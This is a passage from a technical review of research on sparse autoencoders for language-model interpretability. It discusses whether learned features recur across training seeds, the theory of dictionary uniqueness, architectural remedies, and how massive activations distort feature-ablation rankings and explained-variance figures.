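The share of features that recur depends heavily on the type of SAE. The table gives selected results, all for dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same GPT-2 layer. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

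| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

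TopK and BatchTopK give nearly the same results, so it makes little difference whether the limit on active features applies to each token or to a whole batch. Among TopK SAEs, a larger k improves reconstruction but makes features less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable but reconstructs worst. The tradeoff between stability and reconstruction varies by architecture. JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and has about a third as many unstable features, although it uses more active features per token.

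### Longer training and larger dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained the TopK SAE with k = 64 on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell early and then levelled off near 8%. It was 9.8% in their standard run of 1 billion tokens, so ten times as much data lowered it by less than two percentage points. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

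In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion. For BatchTopK SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the fraction of features shared with the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's by 25 million tokens, so stopping training when reconstruction levels off is too early to get reproducible features.

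Even these figures may be too high. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index in both SAEs (feature 2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). Feature order is arbitrary, so this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. The runs probably shared a seed, as the Gemma Scope SAEs did.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a subset of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. Both SAEs must minimise the same objective, the sample must represent the data well enough, training must approach the minimum, and the minimum must correspond to a single set of features. More data makes the sample more representative and may help training, but it cannot make the solution unique.

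The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose concluded from the falling share of features that recur that SAEs diverge as they grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a larger SAE keeps the common features of a smaller one and adds rarer ones. They trained SAEs on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, and about 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger size, up to 131,072 features. They compared sizes rather than seeds, but the two findings are compatible because the share of features that recur can fall while their number rises.

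Gerasimov and colleagues found that enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the share of unstable features from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Larger dictionaries may need longer training before their features stabilize, in which case a comparison at a fixed number of training tokens mixes the effect of dictionary size with that of insufficient training.

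### Predicting stability from a single run

Training 96 SAEs to learn which features of one are reliable takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which features are reliable from one run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each value of k. They labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both other SAEs, unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out the rest.

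They then measured six properties of each feature that need only the one SAE:

- how often it activates
- how strongly it activates when it does
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias, the offset that affects how easily it activates
- neighbor crowding, the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same dictionary

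A logistic regression on these six numbers reached an AUROC of 0.869 at k = 64. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Activation frequency alone reached 0.610, and neighbor crowding alone reached 0.816.

Lim and colleagues found that crowded features recurred more than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. Crowded features might match more often only because they have more chances to land near something in the other dictionary. To check this, the researchers randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its geometry but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted matches no better than chance. Matched features also activated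 on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

The classifier transferred well to other models in the Pythia family. On Pythia 160M it scored 0.846, against 0.852 for a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772, against 0.823 for one trained on GPT-2's labels, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled each property to GPT-2's average and spread. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. It also transferred poorly across training lengths: a classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored at most 0.697 on the same SAE after 1 billion.

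The labels are rougher than Gerasimov and colleagues' estimates. A feature that recurs in 70% of runs has a 49% chance of matching in both of two other runs and being labeled stable. The test also leaves out features that matched in only one SAE, which makes it easier than judging an arbitrary feature. When Lim and colleagues repeated the test with five seeds, the advantage over activation frequency grew slightly, so the small number of runs does not seem to explain the result. Someone with a single SAE could reasonably use such a score to decide which features to distrust, but not to confirm that a feature is stable.

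The share of stable features in their SAEs also fell sharply at high k, from 64% at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128 to 3% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Pythia 70M's activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active features is hardly sparse.

### Why the headline figures differ

| Study | Model | Dictionary size | What counts | Share |
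|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other SAE | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | The same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 91 of 95 SAEs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match in one other SAE, on average | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other SAEs | 64% |

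The two GPT-2 rows describe the same SAEs. The average of p̂ over all features, about 0.75, is also the share of the anchor's features that a typical second SAE reproduces, so it is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The 52% is based on a much stricter criterion.

Several differences could explain the remaining gap between 75% and 42%. Paulo and Belrose used a dictionary twice as large, on a different model and on an MLP's output instead of the residual stream, and they required the encoder vectors to match as well. Training length cannot explain the gap, because they trained on eight times as many tokens, which should have raised the overlap. The choice between one-to-one matching and maximum cosine cannot explain much either. No published experiment varies the other factors one at a time between the two setups, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

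The choice of 0.7 as the threshold also has a large effect on the measured overlap. Ghosh and colleagues found that, for a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, the 50-million-token run shared 18% of its features with the reference at a threshold of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3.

Comparing activations instead of directions can also change the answer. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the activation similarity of two features, whose activations are h and h′, as:

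E[h h′] / √(E[h²] E[h′²])

E is the average over tokens. The score is 1 when the two features are always active together in the same proportion, and 0 when they are never active together.

Activation similarity and decoder cosine can disagree completely. In the earlier case, one SAE has a single punctuation feature and another has separate features for commas and brackets. If all three features have the same decoder vector, every decoder cosine is 1. If commas and brackets each account for half of the squared activation, the punctuation feature's activation similarity to each is √0.5, or about 0.71, which barely passes the matching threshold. If the second SAE instead splits punctuation evenly into three features, each similarity drops to 0.58, which is too low to match. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that two features can be active on exactly the same tokens while their decoder vectors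 are perpendicular.

They propose letting a feature match several features in the other dictionary. Their method weights each feature by its share of its dictionary's total squared activation, then finds the smallest total penalty for moving one dictionary's weights onto the other's, where moving weight between less similar features adds a larger penalty. For example, a punctuation feature can send half its weight to a comma feature and half to a bracket feature. The total penalty measures how different the dictionaries are, and each feature's contribution shows where they differ. Rarely active features have little weight and hardly affect the total, so the method is better suited to comparing whole dictionaries than to finding rare features.

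Lim and colleagues note as a limitation that they fed every run the same activations in the same order, which probably makes the SAEs easier to match. Paulo and Belrose did the same, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Even with the same text, another team would normally shuffle the data differently, so it should expect to recover somewhat fewer features than these figures suggest.

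## Why features fail to recur, and what makes them recur more often

Mathematicians had worked out the conditions under which data determine a sparse dictionary before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Trained SAEs violate these conditions in several ways, and researchers disagree about which violation causes most of the instability.

### When data determine a dictionary

The condition concerns the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, adds up to zero). Any three vectors in a plane are dependent, so a dictionary with three vectors in one plane has a spark of at most 3. If at most k features are active at once, the condition is:

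spark(D) > 2k

Suppose two different codes, z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produced the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of 2k or fewer dictionary vectors would be linearly dependent. The condition rules this out, so each activation has only one sparse code.

The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues cite, described earlier, extends this result from the codes to the dictionary. In symbols, two dictionaries A and A′ that meet its conditions are related by:

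A′ = APS

P is a matrix that reorders the columns, and S is a diagonal matrix that rescales them.

Song and colleagues argue that training pushes TopK SAEs towards the spark condition, under which no two sparse codes produce the same activation. The condition holds if the encoder can recover every sparse code from the activation it produces, because the encoder returns only one code per activation. But training rewards recovery only for activations that occur in the data, while the condition covers every combination of k features, including combinations that no text produces.

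Checking the spark condition directly is not feasible for a large dictionary, because computing the spark is NP-hard. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note this in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. People instead use simpler tests based on the cosine similarity between dictionary vectors. One classical test guarantees unique codes if every pair of vectors has an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1), which is about 0.008 for k = 64. No set of 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions can pass at that k, because at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more. Codes can still be unique when the test fails. The spark condition also requires that 2k be no greater than the number of dimensions n, because any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent. The SAEs with k = 256 that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia 70M, which has 512 dimensions, were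 exactly at this limit, and almost none of their features were stable.

Training may fail to find a dictionary that satisfies the condition. Real SAEs never reach the perfect reconstruction that the theorem assumes, and training can stop at a local optimum. Features that always occur together can merge, as in the earlier example. The dictionary may also be the wrong size.

### A measure of consistency, and a test against known features

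Song and colleagues measure agreement between runs by the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of d features each:

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/d) · max over σ of Σᵢ |aᵢ · a′σ(i)| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′σ(i)‖)

Here σ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the features, and the absolute value makes the sign of a vector irrelevant. In the three-feature example from the previous section, the best pairing has a total similarity of 1.75, so PW-MCC is 0.58, although only one of the three features has a similarity above 0.7.

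Song and colleagues tested whether agreement between runs indicates correct features by building activations from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with three directions active in each of 50,000 examples. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size, and the TopK SAE the correct k. The average similarity between learned and true features was 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for the ReLU SAE. The ReLU result may be little better than chance, because in 8 dimensions the closest of 16 random vectors to any given direction typically has an absolute cosine of nearly 0.7, and one-to-one matching lowers the average only somewhat. PW-MCC and similarity to the true features rose together during training, which is the main reason for using PW-MCC when the true features are unknown.

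Similarity to the true features and PW-MCC differ when the dictionary is the wrong size. In the oversized case mentioned earlier, with 160 learned features for 80 true ones, similarity was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, they were 0.75 and 0.60.

A single SAE can have too many features for common concepts and too few for rare ones. In text, a few concepts are common and most are rare. When Song and colleagues imitated this distribution with groups of true features, a group's share of the dictionary grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group that was twice as common got about 2.6 times as many features.

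On real activations from Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 after 500 million tokens, compared with about 0.15 for random directions in a space of that size. Matched features that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues had a language model explain both features in a sample of matched pairs and rate how similar the explanations were, from 1 to 10. Pairs whose features had a similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, had an average rating of 8.3, while the worst-matched pairs averaged 1.7.

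### One subspace, divided differently by each run

Correct sizing and complete training would not remove all of the instability, because basis ambiguity would remain. In this case, described earlier, every run finds the same subspace but divides it differently. The spark condition then fails. Once three features share a plane, the spark is at most 3, which is too low for any k above 1.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such subspaces using effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of vectors really occupies. It is computed from the singular values σⱼ, which describe how far the set extends along each of its main directions:

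effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ), where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ

The effective rank of a set of vectors is 1 if they are all parallel, and n if they extend equally in n perpendicular directions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, features that reappeared in at most 5% of runs had an effective rank of about 500, and those that reappeared in at most 1% had about 450. Equally large samples of stable features had about 620, so the unstable features are concentrated in fewer directions.

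Next they tested whether the subspace carries over between seeds. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as that SAE's own main directions did. Spaces this large overlap a good deal by chance, so a second test is more informative. They trained a logistic regression to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors, and it worked almost equally well on another SAE. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged features that are unstable with the share of unstable features it flags, was about 0.73 for features that never reappeared. Unstable features from different runs thus tend to point into the same region of activation space, even though the individual vectors do not match.

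The toy model mentioned earlier uses synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 point in general directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of 8 features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly across seeds, but the learned features matched to the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

That figure is lower than pure rotation within the plane would produce. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees on either side, which covers about a quarter of the directions in a plane. One randomly placed vector in the second SAE would match about a quarter of the time, and 20 vectors spread around the plane would almost always include a match. The SAEs must have learned only a few vectors in the plane, or vectors that point partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the ambiguity as "rotations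 or mixtures", and mixtures with directions outside the plane may matter as much as rotations.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such subspaces in language models. Many concepts vary continuously, and models seem to represent them along curved surfaces, or manifolds, instead of single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a curved bowl. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster towards "Thursday" changed the output probabilities smoothly.

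An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of features that span the space containing it and are all active at every point, or with features that each cover a different part of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs of five types fell between the two, with many partly redundant features covering overlapping parts of the manifold, a pattern they call dilution. For calendar years, most of these SAEs learned some features that responded to the last digit, and so to every tenth year, and others that indicated the decade.

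This tiling is unstable because a smooth curve doesn't determine where one tile should end and the next begin, so two seeds can place the boundaries differently and reconstruct the data equally well. Bhalla and colleagues propose this as an explanation of the earlier seed results, but their main experiments compare SAE types and sparsity levels, not seeds. They also found that decoder cosines were poor at showing which features belong to the same manifold, while statistics on which features fire together, or avoid firing together, worked much better. Anyone testing whether two SAEs found the same manifold would therefore need to compare groups of features by when they fire, since a similarity threshold on single vectors could miss the match.

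### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies limit the solutions that training can reach. The L1 penalty in older ReLU SAEs may already do this, which would explain why those SAEs are so stable and reconstruct less well. Another simple option is to penalise the SAE's weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook did this for SAEs on Pythia 70M by adding the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the loss. Among live features (those whose encoder and decoder vectors still point in related directions), the share that recurred by the strict encoder-and-decoder criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%.

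However, the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. At k = 40, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn largely the same ones, but they did not train one. Their baseline was also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of its features had a decoder match in another run. Lim and colleagues used a dictionary half the size on the same model and found that 64% of features matched in both of two other runs.

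Gerasimov and colleagues instead changed the loss to give more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This reduced instability but substantially lowered explained variance, which was bound to fall because it is based on ordinary squared error and training now optimised a different objective.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the dictionary vectors can point. They first group the activations into 32,000 clusters. Every dictionary vector must then be a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction:

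D = WC + Λ

C holds the centres, the weights in each row of W are non-negative and sum to one, and Λ is a correction of limited length. These constraints are meant to keep features close to directions that occur in the data. On DINOv2, an image model, the average matched similarity between runs was 0.93, against 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE, with almost the same explained variance (89.3% against 89.5%).

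That would fix the problem with almost no downside, but *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found a flaw in the comparison. The archetypal SAEs all started from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random vectors. The paper reran the comparison on DINOv2 and Pythia 160M, adding an ordinary TopK SAE that also started from the shared centres. Distance between dictionaries is one minus the average matched cosine, so lower means more similar.

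| SAE | Distance between runs, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance between runs, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start had better agreement across runs and better reconstruction than the archetypal one. When the archetypal SAEs on Pythia started from different random dictionaries, they converged more slowly than ordinary ones. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to its nearest counterpart was about 0.35, against 0.17 for TopK. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and images of rabbits, and they did not tune the settings, so the archetypal constraint might help elsewhere. Gerasimov and colleagues also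 failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

Wang and colleagues make the order of the features meaningful. Their ordered SAEs must reconstruct each activation from only the first ℓ features, averaged over different values of ℓ:

loss = Σℓ p(ℓ) ‖x − x̂(first ℓ features)‖²

The probabilities p(ℓ) weight the cut-offs. Early features contribute at every cut-off and late ones at only a few, so the most useful features should come first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use only a few cut-offs. Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect minimum recovers the true features in order of frequency, but the proof assumes the spark condition. The ordering therefore removes only the ambiguity of order, which matching algorithms already handle.

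In a synthetic test with 100 true features, ordered SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true features, compared with 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The gain was smaller on Google's Gemma-2 2B. The ordered SAEs agreed more on the order of features and on the first thousand or so features, but their average similarity over the whole dictionary was lower than that of Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed slightly worse and take more computation to train.

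Two other remedies appear to avoid a reconstruction cost. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that in ordinary SAEs the dot product of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors is often close to zero, and that such features tend to be uninterpretable. A feature that detects a direction should also write it. If one feature reconstructs an activation perfectly by itself, ignoring the offsets, the dot product has to be 1, so they fix it at 1 for every feature by computing the encoder vector e from a free vector v and the decoder vector d:

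e = v + ((1 − v · d) / ‖d‖²) d

On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs trained this way agreed more across seeds throughout training. They also reconstructed activations better and had almost no dead features (features that never activate). Having fewer dead features may explain part of the gain in agreement, because a dead feature gets little training and may stay near its random starting point.

The other approach is to pool features from several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the dictionaries of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and trained the result briefly on about 2 million tokens. The resulting SAE reached almost the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Scores on four benchmark tasks changed little, with two rising slightly and two falling. The method requires training several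 SAEs to obtain one, although a modest number was enough.

### The right features, or only the same ones

Two runs that start from the same dictionary will end with similar ones, so their agreement can come from the shared starting point rather than the data. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points move towards each other. Stabilisation is better evidence because the data and the loss must have brought the runs together. They check for it by plotting the distance between runs throughout training.

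Stabilisation shows only that the data and the loss favour a solution, which can still be wrong. Ordering, weight penalties and alignment all add assumptions about what features are like, and they converge on the truth only if those assumptions are right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong ordering could suppress other equally valid bases. Pooling also assumes that the features that recur most are the best. When Gerasimov and colleagues continued training the pooled dictionary, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

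In some cases, the data determine the true features but the SAE does not find them. In the synthetic model with 20 features in a plane, Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations with only one unstable SAE feature active, subtracted the contribution of the stable features, and sorted what remained into 20 clusters. The cluster centres lay much closer to the true features than the SAE's own vectors did. However, the method relied on knowing that there were 20 features, and using the corrected vectors in the SAE did not improve reconstruction. By contrast, a smooth manifold may have no true set of separate features to recover.

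The most direct way to test whether SAEs find the right features is to use data whose true features are known. Fel and colleagues made images by combining pictures of four objects, trained SAEs on a vision model's activations for these images, and checked whether some feature identified each object. Archetypal SAEs scored between 0.94 and 0.96, while ordinary SAEs scored between 0.80 and 0.83. The critique of their stability results does not cover this test, and Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits. Running the same test on an ordinary TopK SAE initialised from the same cluster centres would show whether the advantage comes from the constraint or the initialisation.

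## Whether the features that fail to recur matter to the model

If unstable features had little effect on what a model does, researchers could mostly ignore them. Two papers from 2026 tested this, and their results appear to conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from an SAE's reconstruction does little harm. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the features whose removal does the most harm are the least likely to recur.

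### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the stable features of their GPT-2 SAEs, which recur in nearly all runs, with the unstable ones, which recur in almost none. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, and the stable ones more often reached high values. To allow for this, the researchers set either N random stable features or 4N random unstable ones to zero, and averaged over ten random draws for each N. Matching the groups on firing rate alone would take about 2.4 unstable features per stable one, so the ratio of four to one gives the unstable group some extra weight.

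Gerasimov and colleagues then measured how much explained variance the SAE lost, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reduced reconstruction replaced its own activations. Removing 4N unstable features lowered explained variance only slightly and did modest damage to the predictions. Removing N stable features did substantially more damage on both measures. They show these effects as curves and describe them in words, which makes the ordering clear but doesn't give a precise ratio.

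The two groups also respond to different things. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, and Gerasimov and colleagues counted how often certain words appeared in the explanations that predicted their feature's activity well.

| Word in the explanation | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
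| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Typical unstable features fired on words beginning with "Tro", words ending in "-el", or surnames beginning with "Hart". Typical stable features fired on reflexive pronouns, "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, or words for uncertain situations. The difference is consistent enough that GPT-5, after seeing 100 labelled explanations, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy. Text contains far more letter patterns than a dictionary can represent, which may be one reason why different runs learn different ones.

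Stable features were also much more likely to have a close match in an SAE trained on the next layer, so directions that recur across seeds tend to persist from one layer to the next.

### Ranking features by the damage their removal does

Delisle and Tan tested whether the features that matter most to a model recur across seeds. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on a middle layer of each of ten language models, with dictionaries four times as wide as the activation vector (3,072 features for GPT-2). They set each feature to zero in turn, ranked the features by how much this raised the next-token loss, and checked whether the top 50 had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in an SAE trained from another seed.

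In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random. The results were similar for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models. The pattern reversed in Google's two Gemma 2 models, where around 90% of the top 50 recurred, against 58% of the whole dictionary. Something present in GPT-2 and Qwen but largely missing from Gemma must be putting irreproducible features at the top of the list.

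### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to a few very large activation values, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) first described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the median activation had a magnitude of about 0.2, while the largest was around 2,000. The very large values always appeared in the same two positions of the activation vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occur only on the first token.

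The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their mean values did not change accuracy. These values act like built-in constants, and attention heads put much of their weight on the tokens where they occur.

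Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) followed these values through the layers in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream. Later blocks add little in these positions, so the values persist until one or a few late blocks write the same amounts with the opposite sign. The affected positions spike together in almost fixed proportions, so the spikes all lie close to a single line in activation space.

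That line dominates any measure based on variance. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most. Variance depends on squared distance from the mean, so a few tokens very far from the mean can account for nearly all of it. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens had unusually long activation vectors, and PC1 accounted for 96.7% of the variance. Without the first token of each passage, the leading component accounted for only 3.9%.

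### Many exact ways to rebuild one direction

PC1 itself is well defined. What varies from run to run is how an SAE rebuilds it. Suppose that an activation lies exactly on the line, so that x = av, where v is the unit vector along PC1 and a is a large positive number. One feature pointing along v reconstructs it perfectly. So do two features that lean away from v in opposite directions. If u is any unit vector perpendicular to v, and θ any angle between 0 and 90 degrees, take:

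d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If each feature has the activation a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly av. The TopK loss counts only reconstruction error, so it does not favor one solution over another, as long as k allows two features. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such a signal perfectly, and that two of these SAEs can have decoder vectors arbitrarily close to perpendicular.

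At θ = 60°, each feature's activation is a. If a second seed gives the same angle but a vector u′ perpendicular to u, every feature of the first SAE has a cosine similarity of cos²θ = 0.25 with every feature of the second, so none of them recurs even though both SAEs are perfect.

The same example shows why these features look so important. Removing d₊ alone leaves a squared error of a², the same as if the SAE had reconstructed nothing. Three quarters of that error lies along u, a direction in which the original activation had no component. Removing both features leaves the same squared error, but none of it lies along u. Ablating one feature therefore breaks a cancellation and adds a large, artificial signal along a direction the model may use for something else.

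Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The parts along PC1 do matter to the model, but mainly as a group. Removing them from all of Qwen's top 50 features at once did more than twice as much damage as removing the perpendicular parts.

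They also sorted features by alignment with PC1, measured as the squared cosine between a feature's decoder vector and v. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the ordinary rate. A few dictionaries contained one or two features with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these recurred in every run. Each model had 38 to 106 features in between, about 1% of the live ones, and these almost never recurred. Delisle and Tan call them "tiles" because together they cover PC1. On GPT-2's tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features had an alignment of 0.01 or more.

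Gao and colleagues had earlier found pairs of features in GPT-2 small with nearly opposite decoder vectors, including one pair for the first token position, and guessed that one member of each pair cancelled spurious activity in the other. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that most features active on more than 30% of tokens belong to such pairs. It interpreted each pair as representing a single line, which takes two features because SAE activations cannot be negative.

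### How explained variance hides the error

Massive activations also distort the standard measure of reconstruction quality. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the two squared errors add up, so the unexplained share of the variance is a weighted average:

U(total) = w · U(PC1) + (1 − w) · U(rest)

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, because errors there would dominate the loss. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, less than 0.3% of the total error lay along it. Dropping that term and rearranging gives:

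U(rest) / U(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the ratio is 1/0.00112, or about 890. The SAEs left 0.037% of the total variance unexplained. Multiplying by 890 gives 33%, so about a third of the variation between ordinary tokens is missing from the reconstruction. In GPT-2 the ratio is about 32, and SAEs that explain 99.6% of the total variance explain 86% of the variation between ordinary tokens.

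The distortion depends on how researchers prepare the activations. OpenAI's public GPT-2 SAEs rescale each activation to a standard length, and their ratio is only 1.03. The median ratio is close to 1 for Google's original Gemma Scope SAEs and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2.

### Removing the component, filtering the list, or adding a penalty

For new SAEs, Delisle and Tan recommend removing PC1 before training. They subtract each activation's component along v, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back when they pass the reconstruction to the model. For an existing SAE, they leave the dictionary unchanged and drop from the ranking any feature with an alignment of 0.01 or more. The table shows how many of the features recur in another run.

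| Model | PC1's share of variance | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, filtered | Top 50, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
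| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Removing PC1 also improved the reconstruction of everything else, by a third in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Part of that gain comes from the extra number the method stores for each token, but most of it remained when Delisle and Tan cut k to 63 to compensate.

A third correction adds the L1 penalty of ReLU SAEs, with a weight β, to the TopK loss. In the two-feature solution above, the activations add up to a/cos θ, which is 2a at 60°, while the activation of a single aligned feature is only a. The penalty therefore breaks the tie in favour of features that point along PC1. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% with no penalty to 15%, 52% and 95% as β increased to 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. This also helps explain why 95% to 100% of the top 50 features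 of ReLU SAEs recurred in every model that Delisle and Tan tried.

However, the penalty did not work quite as the two-feature example suggests. At β = 0.3, most of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with PC1, and the number of such features had grown from about 65 to about 1,300, but 72% of them now recurred. The penalty also needs care, because in another of Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, with a somewhat different training setup, the same β left only 53 live features and an SAE that reconstructed nothing outside PC1.

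None of these corrections makes SAEs stable in general. With PC1 removed, 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary recurred, about the same as before.

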